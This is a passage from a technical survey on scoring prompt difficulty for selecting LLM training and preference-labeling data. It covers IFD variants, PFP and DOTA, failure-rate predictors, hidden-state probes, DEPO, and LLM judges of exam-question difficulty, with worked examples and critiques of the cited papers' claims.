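Q is the prompt and A is the reference response. L(A|Q) is the model's average loss per token on the response with the prompt, and L(A) is the average loss without it. IFD is the ratio L(A|Q)/L(A), so it is 0.5 if the prompt halves the loss and 1 if the prompt makes no difference. A higher score means the prompt helped the model less, which the paper interprets as the instruction being harder to follow.

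Most later papers use a different formula under the same name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, from largely the same team, divide perplexities instead of losses:

IFD = PPL(A|Q) / PPL(A) = exp( L(A|Q) − L(A) )

This version depends on the difference between the losses, not their ratio. *T-SHIRT* (2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) also use this version. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which is about generating hardware code, keeps the original ratio of losses.

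The two versions can rank examples differently. Suppose the prompt cuts the loss on one response from 2.0 to 1.2 and on another from 0.6 to 0.3. The first example looks harder by loss ratio (0.60 versus 0.50), but the second looks harder by perplexity ratio (0.45 versus 0.74). A reported IFD score is therefore ambiguous unless the paper gives its formula.

A made-up comparison shows how both versions can mislead. One prompt asks how to adjust bicycle gears, and its reference is a long set of instructions. The other asks "Can I freeze bread?", and its reference is "Yes".

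| | Long instructions | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the prompt | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Loss without the prompt | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| IFD as a ratio of losses | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| IFD as a ratio of perplexities | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Both versions rate the bread question as much harder. A loss of 1.6 on the single token "Yes" means that the model gives it a probability of 20% without the question. Adding the question raises this only to 22%, perhaps because the model can answer correctly but is more likely to begin with "Bread freezes well". The gear instructions score low because the prompt makes words like "derailleur" and "cable" much more predictable, which doesn't show that the model could write correct instructions.

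This doesn't mean that IFD generally favors short answers. The prompt's total help is log p(A|Q) − log p(A), also called pointwise mutual information. The logarithm of the perplexity ratio is minus this total divided by the number of tokens in the response. If the gear instructions have 200 tokens, the prompt's total help is 0.8 × 200 = 160. Spreading the same help over 800 tokens would raise the perplexity ratio from 0.45 to 0.82, so the longer response would look harder. In practice, *ProDS* (2025) found longer responses among the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD than among the examples its own method selected.

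Copying, by contrast, lowers IFD. When a prompt asks the model to fix the punctuation of a sentence, most of the response is already in the prompt, so IFD is very low even if the correction is subtle.

### The filter at 1

Normally, the prompt makes the response easier to predict. If it makes the response harder to predict, IFD rises above 1, and *From Quantity to Quality* takes this as a sign that the response doesn't match the prompt, as when a question about tax is paired with a pasta recipe. The usual rule is to discard everything at or above 1 and select the highest scores below it. Both versions of IFD equal 1 when the two losses are equal, so the cutoff discards the same examples with either version.

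*Quality over Quantity* points out that the boundary follows from the definition and needs no tuning. But the most desirable examples score just below that boundary, close to the ones the filter discards. In the example, "Yes" scores 0.94 with a probability of 22% and might well make the shortlist. If reading the question had instead lowered its probability slightly, from 20.2% to 19.8%, the score would be just over 1 and the filter would discard it as a mismatch. For short responses, small differences in wording can determine whether an example is selected or discarded.

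### Scoring with a small model

The original method required brief training before scoring, because a model that has only learned to continue text is poor at following instructions. The team trained the model on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, and then used it to score the full dataset.

*Superfiltering* dropped the training step and used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, as the scorer to select data for Llama 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. This made scoring about 20 times faster. To test whether GPT-2 could replace the larger scorer, *Superfiltering* measured the rank correlation between its IFD scores and those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three instruction-tuning datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models ordered the data identically.

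| Dataset | Rank correlation | Shared picks in the top 5% | Shared picks in the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

The two models' rankings are fairly consistent over the whole dataset (the paper calls them highly consistent), but most of GPT-2's top picks differ from the larger model's. Those picks matter most to a developer with a small labeling budget. GPT-2 still does much better than random selection, which would give an overlap of 5% in the top 5%.

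The high correlations also raise doubts about what IFD measures. GPT-2 is far worse than Llama 2 at following instructions, yet its IFD scores put examples in much the same order. A large part of the score must therefore reflect how the prompt and response fit together as text rather than what either model can do.

The part that does depend on the model can change quickly. In *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024) recomputed IFD after one pass of training and found that 55% of the examples in the new top 5% were not in the original top 5%. They therefore recompute scores before each pass, but only for the examples that ranked highest at the start.

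Han and Huang tested whether examples with high IFD also help a model with related tasks. They showed the model one example and measured how much this lowered the IFD of similar ones. They state in their abstract that difficulty correlates negatively with this benefit, but the rank correlations they report are positive (0.39 and 0.26). The relationship was weaker among the hardest examples. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by benefit shared 10.1% of their examples, about what would be expected by chance.

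### The missing response

IFD needs a reference response, and a prompt pool has none. With finished preference data, researchers usually compute IFD on the chosen response, but nobody knows which response that is before the data is labeled.

IFD can still be useful for analyzing preference data after labeling. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) rewrites prompts to improve preference learning and uses IFD to check that the rewritten prompts weren't simply easier. Mean IFD rose from 0.6423 to 0.6823, so the researchers concluded that easier tasks were unlikely to explain the improvement. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because IFD also goes up when a prompt fits its response less closely.

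The simplest substitute for a reference is a response sampled from the policy. Preference training usually needs such samples anyway, so this adds little computation if the developer already planned to generate responses for the whole pool. But the substitution changes what the score measures. A reference response can be better than anything the policy would write, and a high loss on it can be a sign of this. The policy's own response is, by construction, likely under the policy given the prompt, so the score measures how strongly the prompt influences what the policy writes, regardless of the response's quality.

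Suppose the reference response for the Phaistos Disc prompt says that nobody has deciphered the script. A policy that always invents a translation would assign this response a low probability, and the high loss would signal a problem. If the developer scores the policy's invented translation instead, the loss is low with the prompt and much higher without it, so IFD is low and the prompt looks easy, although the policy fails every time.

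The filter at 1 also stops working when the model samples the responses itself. By a standard result in information theory, the prompt's total help is then never negative on average. Scores above 1 become uncommon, and they no longer indicate a mismatched response, because the policy wrote each response for its prompt.

A developer could instead have a stronger model write the reference. This restores the comparison with a better answer, but the score then also reflects differences in style between the two models. The developer must also generate a response for every prompt in the pool, including the many that won't make the shortlist. Parkar and colleagues cite the cost of generation and the uneven quality of synthetic responses as reasons to select from the prompts alone.

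If the developer has already sampled two responses per prompt, they can also compute IFD for both and average the scores. This needs no label, but it has the same weakness as using one sample, because a prompt looks easy if the policy is confidently wrong in both responses.

### Preference Perplexity and DOTA

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, adapt perplexity to preference pairs. Their score, Preference Perplexity (PFP), compares how probable the policy finds the two responses:

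PFP = log π(r|x) − log π(c|x)

Here c is the chosen response and r is the rejected one. The score is high when the policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so it is a kind of pair difficulty. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the policy already calculates these probabilities while generating the responses. However, it requires two sampled responses and a judgment of which is better, which the team gets from a reward model.

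PFP sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, whereas ordinary perplexity averages them. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the policy has an average loss of 1 per token on both. PFP is then −100 − (−200) = 100, a high score that comes entirely from the difference in length. If the labels were swapped, PFP would be −100.

The team presents PFP as a cheap estimate of how strongly a pair would change the policy in training. Their argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the policy:

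gradient = −β · σ(−gap) · ∇[ log π(c|x) − log π(r|x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters. If the policy stays close to the frozen reference model, the implicit reward gap is near zero and σ(−gap) is near one half for every pair. The size of the gradient then depends on the last factor, the rate of change of the log-probability difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that pairs with a larger difference produce larger gradients.

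That conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of a quantity doesn't in general determine how fast it changes. In the simplest case, a model chooses between two one-token responses by giving each a raw score, and the difference in log-probability equals the difference in raw scores. Raising one score by 1 always changes the difference by 1, whether the difference was 0 or 50. The argument also treats σ(−gap) as constant, although this is the factor that depends on how wrong the policy is. PFP may still be a useful score, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

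The selection system built around PFP, DOTA, avoids generating responses for the whole pool:

1. It generates labeled pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. It uses them to train an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, so that each prompt's vector lies close to that of the pair it produced.
2. It groups all the prompts into clusters by their vectors. For HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, the recommended number was 125.
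3. It draws prompts from the cluster with the highest average PFP so far, plus a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and DOTA updates the cluster's average.
4. Once it has pairs for 30% of the pool, it trains the policy on them. It goes through three such rounds of selection and training.

The third step uses earlier labels to help predict which unlabeled prompts will produce high-scoring pairs. A developer who pays for human labels could do the same by buying them in batches, but each batch would have to wait for the previous one, which is awkward when experts need to be booked weeks ahead.

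The paper reports that DOTA cuts computation by a factor of three without losing accuracy. The Llama-3-8B results show where the saving comes from. They give computation in EFLOPs (one EFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) and accuracy as the average over nine tests with objective answers.

| Method | Computation (EFLOPs) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 19.80 | 42.43% |
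| Top 30% by PFP, after generating pairs for all prompts | 10.80 | 42.74% |
| DOTA, 30% of prompts | 5.97 | 42.79% |
| Random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25% |

DOTA needs less than a third of the computation required for the full pool, but this saving comes from using fewer prompts, since a random 30% of the pool needs slightly less computation than DOTA. DOTA's selection method raises accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over random selection with almost the same computation. Its clustering also saves computation compared with ranking every pair by PFP, which requires generating responses for the whole pool first.

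## Predicting how often the policy will fail

Measuring difficulty by sampling requires generating many responses. Xiao and colleagues settled on ten per prompt. At that rate, the 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, the public collection they used, need 610,000 responses. A developer can avoid much of this work by generating and grading responses for only some of the prompts and predicting the results for the rest.

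### Failure rate and mean reward

For prompts with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming tasks, the target is the failure rate, the probability that a response sampled from the policy is wrong. A developer estimates it by sampling K responses and calculating the share that are wrong. The estimate is rough when K is small. If the policy fails half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five samples and 7 with fifty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used fifty samples per prompt for small models but five for a 20-billion-parameter model, because sampling from it took a lot of compute.

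Most preference prompts, such as "Suggest a name for my bakery", have no checkable answer. The usual substitute is the mean reward of several responses, but preference labels don't fix how one prompt's rewards compare with another's. To see why, let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. Now define a second reward model that adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt:

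R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x)

For a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the constant cancels:

R′(x, y₁) − R′(x, y₂) = [R(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [R(x, y₂) + c(x)] = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so both models have the same training likelihood, but their mean rewards for a prompt differ by the constant c(x).

Suppose the policy's mean reward is 2 on the bakery prompt and −1 on the request to translate the Phaistos Disc. A second reward model that scores every response to the disc prompt 4 points higher would fit the preference labels equally well, but it would raise that prompt's mean to 3 and make it look easier than the bakery prompt.

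In real reward models, these constants aren't random, and the evidence is mixed on how meaningful they are. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on HelpSteer2, where average human ratings barely differ from prompt to prompt, yet between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58.

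They also tried removing the levels by subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. They then kept the top 30% of all responses. On HelpSteer, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The levels therefore carry information about quality, at least on that dataset, though Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that they will.

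Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest two reasons, which they describe as speculation. Reward models are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push them toward a single scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

Other kinds of training data can determine the levels. If people rate each response on an absolute scale, a reward model trained to predict the ratings loses accuracy when it adds an arbitrary constant to its scores for a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. These comparisons would tie the prompts' levels together, because the two constants would no longer cancel. But labelers would then have to compare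 responses to unrelated requests, such as a bakery name and a translation.

### Predictors that read the prompt's text

The predictors differ in what they read and whose results they learn from.

| Predictor | Input | Training labels | Output | Work for each new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | The prompt's text | The policy's graded responses to other prompts | Success rate or mean reward | One run of a small model |
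| Hidden-state probe | The policy's internal state after reading the prompt | The policy's graded responses to other prompts | Success rate, or success or failure | One pass of the policy over the prompt, with no response generated |
| Multi-model scorer | The prompt's text | Many models' benchmark results | How likely an average model is to fail | One run of the scorer |

A simple text predictor uses TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one as a baseline on about 4,000 competition math problems. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.47 with the measured success rate, depending on the policy.

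Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted mean reward, which makes their work the closest to preference labeling. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then used an off-the-shelf embedding model to turn each prompt into 1,024 numbers and trained a linear model to predict the mean reward from those numbers. Training on half of the prompts required 64,000 responses per policy.

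R² measures the share of the variation between prompts that the predictions explain. A value of 0 means they are no more accurate than predicting the average every time. Across five policies, R² was 0.46 to 0.59 with one reward model, 0.29 to 0.45 with a second and 0.22 to 0.44 with a third. Some of this accuracy came from distinguishing kinds of prompts. With the second reward model, R² was −0.21 to 0.18 among math prompts alone and 0.51 to 0.61 among coding prompts. A predictor that does well on a mixed pool can therefore still fail to identify the hardest math prompts in it.

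The predictor also learns the prompt constant, so a low prediction may reflect how the reward model scores that prompt rather than the policy's weakness. The constant cancels when a developer compares two policies on the same prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used such comparisons to choose which of five policies should receive each prompt, and got a better trade-off between reward and cost than by sending every prompt to the same policy. The predictions must therefore contain some information about the policies themselves. However, the constant does not cancel when a developer ranks prompts for a single policy.

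### Probes on the policy's hidden state

Each layer of a language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. Before the policy generates a response, the developer runs it on the prompt and uses the probe to predict success from the hidden state at or near the last token.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model's results on 444 programming tasks, with one attempt per task. The probe's AUROC was 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Prompt length alone reached 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the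 probe still reached 0.84.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared probes with two text baselines on math problems. The table gives AUROC averaged over three datasets. In the first two rows, the policy answered once, always choosing the most probable token. In the last two rows, it answered five times and succeeded if its most common answer was correct.

| Policy | Success rate | Probe | TF-IDF | Prompt length |
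|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe did better than TF-IDF in all four cases but worse than prompt length in one. It also became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, even though the model solved more problems. This is a concern because many current models reason at length before answering.

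The probes were better at predicting which problems people find hard than which ones the policy often fails. On the competition problems, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty scores based on students' results, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the policy's success rate.

Two other papers give reasons to doubt that hidden states add much information beyond the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether answers would be correct was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, a difference within the noise. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer beat a TF-IDF classifier given the same text (AUROC 0.76 against 0.64), but it didn't beat every language model fine-tuned to read that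 text. A fine-tuned text predictor is therefore a fairer comparison than TF-IDF.

Probes did better at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. In the first of these papers, they beat word statistics by 7.4 points on this task. The paper's explanation is that the model determines whether it refuses, so its hidden state must encode that outcome, whereas correctness also depends on the world. With the Phaistos Disc, a probe might detect that the policy is about to offer a translation even if the policy doesn't represent the fact that the script is undeciphered.

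### Difficulty from other models' results

A developer can use results from other models instead of sampling from the policy. To score difficulty for instruction tuning, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, collected about 20,000 examples and had up to 18 models answer each one. They averaged the results into a difficulty score and trained Qwen3-8B to predict it. They chose Qwen3-8B because it predicted held-out scores better than three other base models.

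Collecting the labels took more than 250,000 graded answers, but the resulting scorer can be reused for any policy. Grading errors carry over into the scorer. On some datasets, GPT-4o scored below small open models because it gave correct answers in a format that the grading software didn't recognize.

Two steps in preparing the labels limit what the scorer can learn. Mirza and colleagues removed every example that all the models failed, since many of these were probably faulty. This also removed sound questions that no model could answer, such as the Phaistos Disc prompt. They then subtracted each model's average score on a dataset from its score on each example in that dataset. A typical grade-school problem and a typical competition problem therefore get similar labels if they come from different datasets, even though models fail the competition problem far more often.

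Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts models and questions on a common scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used its simplest form on 25 benchmarks:

P(model solves question) = σ(ability − difficulty)

For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, sampling up to 32 answers per question. They argue that average failure rates are not enough, because a question's difficulty depends on the capability of the models that fail it. This matters when different models have answered different questions. If every model answers every question equally often, this simple form ranks the questions in the same order as their average failure rates.

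The formula, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry, can also adapt difficulty to a particular policy. A developer can estimate the policy's ability from a modest set of questions and then predict its success on the rest. But the formula assumes that the same questions are hard for every model, so it can't represent a policy that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry.

In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) used a single smaller model instead. They had a 3-billion-parameter model answer each of 250 math problems 16 times, then used its success rates as initial estimates for a 7-billion-parameter policy. This took 4,000 responses, which a developer can reuse in later training runs. Unlike a text predictor, this method requires generating responses to every prompt in the pool, though the smaller model needs less compute to do so.

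### A detailed case: DEPO

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, or DEPO, trains its predictor alongside the policy. It aims to speed up reinforcement learning on math problems, not to choose prompts for preference labeling. Its training method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each problem, rewards the correct ones, and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the comparison, and the computation spent generating them is wasted. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, generates responses to extra problems and discards the uninformative groups, while DEPO tries to avoid generating those groups.

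Its BERT predictor uses only the problem's text to estimate the policy's success rate (the average reward of its eight responses) and its perplexity on that text. The policy's ordinary training supplies the labels for both.

Three losses train the predictor:

Loss = success loss + 0.5 · perplexity loss + 3 · ranking loss

The success and perplexity losses are cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. Suppose the predictor gives a 99% chance of success on a problem that the policy always fails. Squared error would multiply the correction signal by 0.99 × 0.01, making it about a hundred times weaker than with cross-entropy, so the predictor would be slow to correct its worst errors. The ranking loss compares pairs of problems and penalizes the predictor unless it rates the harder one as harder by some margin. This keeps the predictor from predicting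 close to the average for every problem.

Training ran for 1,000 steps. DEPO trained the predictor for the first 100 steps without filtering any problems, then kept only those with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%, which removed about 41% of the candidates. The following results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with accuracy averaged over five math benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
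|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DEPO without the ranking loss | 38.8% | 530 |
| DEPO without the perplexity loss | 38.0% | 530 |

DEPO achieved most of DAPO's improvement with 41% fewer GPU hours, based on the paper's own figures (its conclusion gives 50%). Without the perplexity loss, DEPO lost almost all of its gain over GRPO. This is surprising because prompt perplexity only weakly tracks success on math problems, and the paper doesn't establish why the extra target helps so much. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, DEPO's gains over GRPO were smaller on two of three training datasets, at 0.3 and 0.8 points; on the third, the gain was 1.5 points.

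To show the predictor's accuracy, the paper plots predicted rewards following actual rewards during training. This is weak evidence that the predictor can tell easy problems from hard ones, because predicting the current average reward for every problem would produce a similar curve. In a more informative experiment, the team used the predictor to send the 27% of test questions that looked easiest to the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the rest to the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 54.8% when the larger model answered everything. Sending the same share of each benchmark to the smaller model at random would have given about 52.1%. The predictor can therefore tell easy problems from hard ones within a benchmark, but only moderately well.

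If a developer used this design for preference labeling, the predictor would have to learn from mean rewards, with their arbitrary constants, because most preference prompts have no correct answer to check. DEPO also discards the problems with the highest predicted failure rates, which a developer looking for the hardest prompts would label first. Once filtering begins, the predictor gets no new results for the problems it rejects, so it has less chance to correct its mistakes about them. The paper says that its tests cover only math and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and that use on tasks without checkable answers remains to be tested.

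### Why predictions go stale

A predictor trained on the policy's old results will overestimate the difficulty of problems the policy has since learned to solve. Hidden-state probes have an additional problem, because further training changes the hidden states they read.

Keeping a running tally of the policy's successes on each prompt requires no extra responses. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), estimates from past results had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the policy's current success rate. But old results can make the tally too low after the policy improves. Suppose the policy solved a problem in 6 of its first 24 attempts and now solves it every time. After eight more attempts, all correct, the tally is 14 out of 32, or 44%, when the true rate is 100%.

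Researchers have tried several remedies. *CurES* (2025) discards its estimates at the start of each training iteration and samples a few new responses per prompt. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) links related prompts, so that a new result for one also updates the estimates for the others. *SPEED-RL* (2025) generates four to eight responses to each prompt instead of relying on prediction, and continues only with the prompts that look informative.

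Stale predictions are less of a problem when a developer collects all the preference pairs from one fixed policy before training starts, because the predictions only have to hold for that policy. They matter more when labeling happens in rounds. If experts take weeks to label a batch while the policy keeps training, the developer may have chosen the batch for weaknesses the policy no longer has.

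### Why failure doesn't mean disagreement

A preference label needs two responses that differ in quality, and a high failure rate doesn't guarantee this. If p is the policy's success rate, the chance that G sampled responses include both a right and a wrong one is:

P(mixed results) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Sha and colleagues choose prompts using a quantity that is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

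| Failure rate | Two responses: one right, one wrong | Five responses: at least one of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who selects the prompts with the highest predicted failure rates will collect many pairs in which both responses are wrong. Some of these pairs are still worth labeling, but others are not, such as two invented translations of the undeciphered Phaistos Disc.

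A predicted failure rate of 50% can also be misleading. It may mean that the policy fails on half of its attempts, or that it either always succeeds or always fails and the predictor gives each possibility equal probability. Two responses have a 50% chance of giving mixed results in the first case and no chance in the second. Sha and colleagues therefore average the formula over all the success rates consistent with the evidence. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of mixed results from two responses is one third.

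With this approach, 13.8% of the groups of eight responses in the first ten training steps were wasted because the responses were all right or all wrong, compared with 37.9% when the team chose problems at random. Final accuracy on the main test was only slightly higher, at 56.1% versus 54.5%.

For prompts without checkable answers, the mean reward doesn't show how much responses differ either. Two prompts can have the same mean even if one gets five nearly identical responses and the other gets two excellent ones and three poor ones. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) proposes selecting for reward variance when answers can't be checked. The prompt constant doesn't affect variance, because adding the same number to every response's score leaves the spread unchanged. But a reward model can score two responses differently because of their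 length or style, so labeling a high-variance prompt won't necessarily teach the policy anything useful.

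## How closely the scores match measured difficulty

A score computed from the prompt alone can replace sampling only if it ranks prompts in roughly the same order. One check on chat prompts suggests that a language-model judge does this very well. Judges do much worse on exam questions, whose difficulty is known from past results.

### GPT-4o's ratings and mean reward

Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 UltraFeedback prompts, 200 from each quarter of a ranking by mean reward, and sorted the ratings into four equal bins. The bin matched the quarter for more than 85% of the prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

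GPT-4o's 85% agreement with the first reward model is surprisingly high. Prompts near a boundary between quarters are easy to misplace, so if both measures follow a bell curve, 85% agreement requires a correlation of about 0.98. Yet when Xiao and colleagues computed mean rewards with a second reward model, the rank correlation with the first was only about 0.72, and the two models' hardest quarters shared about 9,400 prompts, or 62%. GPT-4o apparently matched the first reward model far better than the second did, even though GPT-4o rated only the questions and the second model scored the responses. The team reports only the agreement rate, so it's hard to tell why.

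Mean reward is also a noisy measure of difficulty. Ten samples per prompt give nearly the same distribution of means as twenty, but the two distributions can match even if many prompts change rank. Xiao and colleagues also support using ten samples by citing a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05, although a low p-value in that test is evidence that the distributions differ.

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) found almost no relationship between a language model's difficulty labels and a reward model's scores in two large instruction-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Creative writing and role play made up much of the "very hard" group, yet rewards were nearly the same at every difficulty level. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because the reward model scored the responses in the datasets, not samples from a small policy. Many multi-turn SmolTalk examples also had the top score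 of 5, which leaves little room for scores to vary with difficulty.

### Agreement between policies

Because a judge's rating doesn't depend on the policy, it can capture only the part of difficulty that policies share. Xiao and colleagues compared mean rewards for two policies, Tulu and Llama, and found a rank correlation of about 0.68, so prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. But the two policies shared only about 59% of their hardest quarter of prompts, or more than 9,000 prompts.

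Both models belong to the Llama family (Tulu's full name is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT), and less similar policies might agree less. The same reward model scored both, so any constant it adds to a prompt's scores appears in both means. If such constants made up 68% of the variance in each policy's means and the rest were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.68 even if the policies had no difficulties in common. That is an extreme case, and the agreement between the two reward models suggests that the levels aren't arbitrary. Still, a comparison that uses only one reward model can't separate shared difficulty from shared constants.

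*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) found that difficulty predictors that use one model's hidden states did notably worse when applied to another model. This is weaker evidence that policies differ in which prompts are hard for them, because models also differ in how they represent the same prompt.

### Ratings of exam questions

Exam questions have correct answers, and the results of many test takers show how hard each one is. Four studies from 2026 asked language models to judge such questions:

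- Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests representative samples of US students. Each model estimated the percentage of students in a grade who would answer correctly.
- Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had models rate questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, from 1 to 10.
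- Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asked for difficulty percentiles on two US licensing exams, USMLE for physicians and PANCE for physician assistants.
- Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admissions test as easy, medium or hard.

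| Exam | Questions | Judges | Correlation with known difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP mathematics | 631 | Ten open models and GPT-4o | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| ENEM | 1,031 | Ten models, each with its best prompt | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| USMLE | 201 | Twelve models | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| PANCE | 158 | Twelve models | 0.02 to 0.49 |
| Reading and writing | 217 | Nine GPT models | 0.23 to 0.60 |

The best medical judge was Claude Opus 5, with rank correlations of 0.443 on USMLE and 0.488 on PANCE. If ratings and difficulty both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.443 means the judge orders about 65% of question pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who selected the tenth of questions rated hardest would get about 30% of the actual hardest tenth, compared with 10% for a random draw. These correlations are modest, but the winner of a 2024 contest on the same USMLE questions reached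 only 0.25, using a model trained for the task.

The judges also tended to rate questions as too easy. On ENEM, all ten models did so, o3 by about 3 points, GPT-4o by about 1.8 and most of the others by about 1. An equal error on every question doesn't affect a shortlist, because the order stays the same. It is a bigger problem when many questions get the same score, as with Gemma 4 31B, which used only ten different percentiles for the 201 USMLE questions and eight for the 158 PANCE questions.

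Xiong and colleagues tried to improve the ratings with a rubric, which Claude Opus 5 wrote after reading hundreds of questions with their known difficulty. With the rubric, every judge spread its scores over more of the scale, but the rank correlation with measured difficulty fell for all five commercial models on both exams.

Average error can be just as misleading. A small Llama 3 model had the lowest root mean square error of the ten ENEM judges, at 1.40 points, because its ratings clustered near the average, but its rank correlation was only 0.10. Giving every question the average rating would have reduced the error to 1.19 without ranking the questions by difficulty.

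Small changes to the prompt or settings also affect the scores. Across eight prompt templates, GPT-4o's ratings of a typical ENEM question had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the admissions test, GPT-4.1's correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.60 when Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, which made its output less random. A developer who reuses another team's judge with different wording or settings can't assume it will be as accurate.

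### Comparing two questions at a time

Judges usually do better when they decide which of two questions is harder than when they rate one question at a time. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tested six open-weight models both ways. For the pairwise method, the judge compared each question with about 40 others and saw every pair in both orders. The Bradley-Terry formula then converted the verdicts into a difficulty score for each question. The table gives rank correlations with known difficulty on 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE questions.

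| Judge | USMLE, ratings | USMLE, comparisons | PANCE, ratings | PANCE, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

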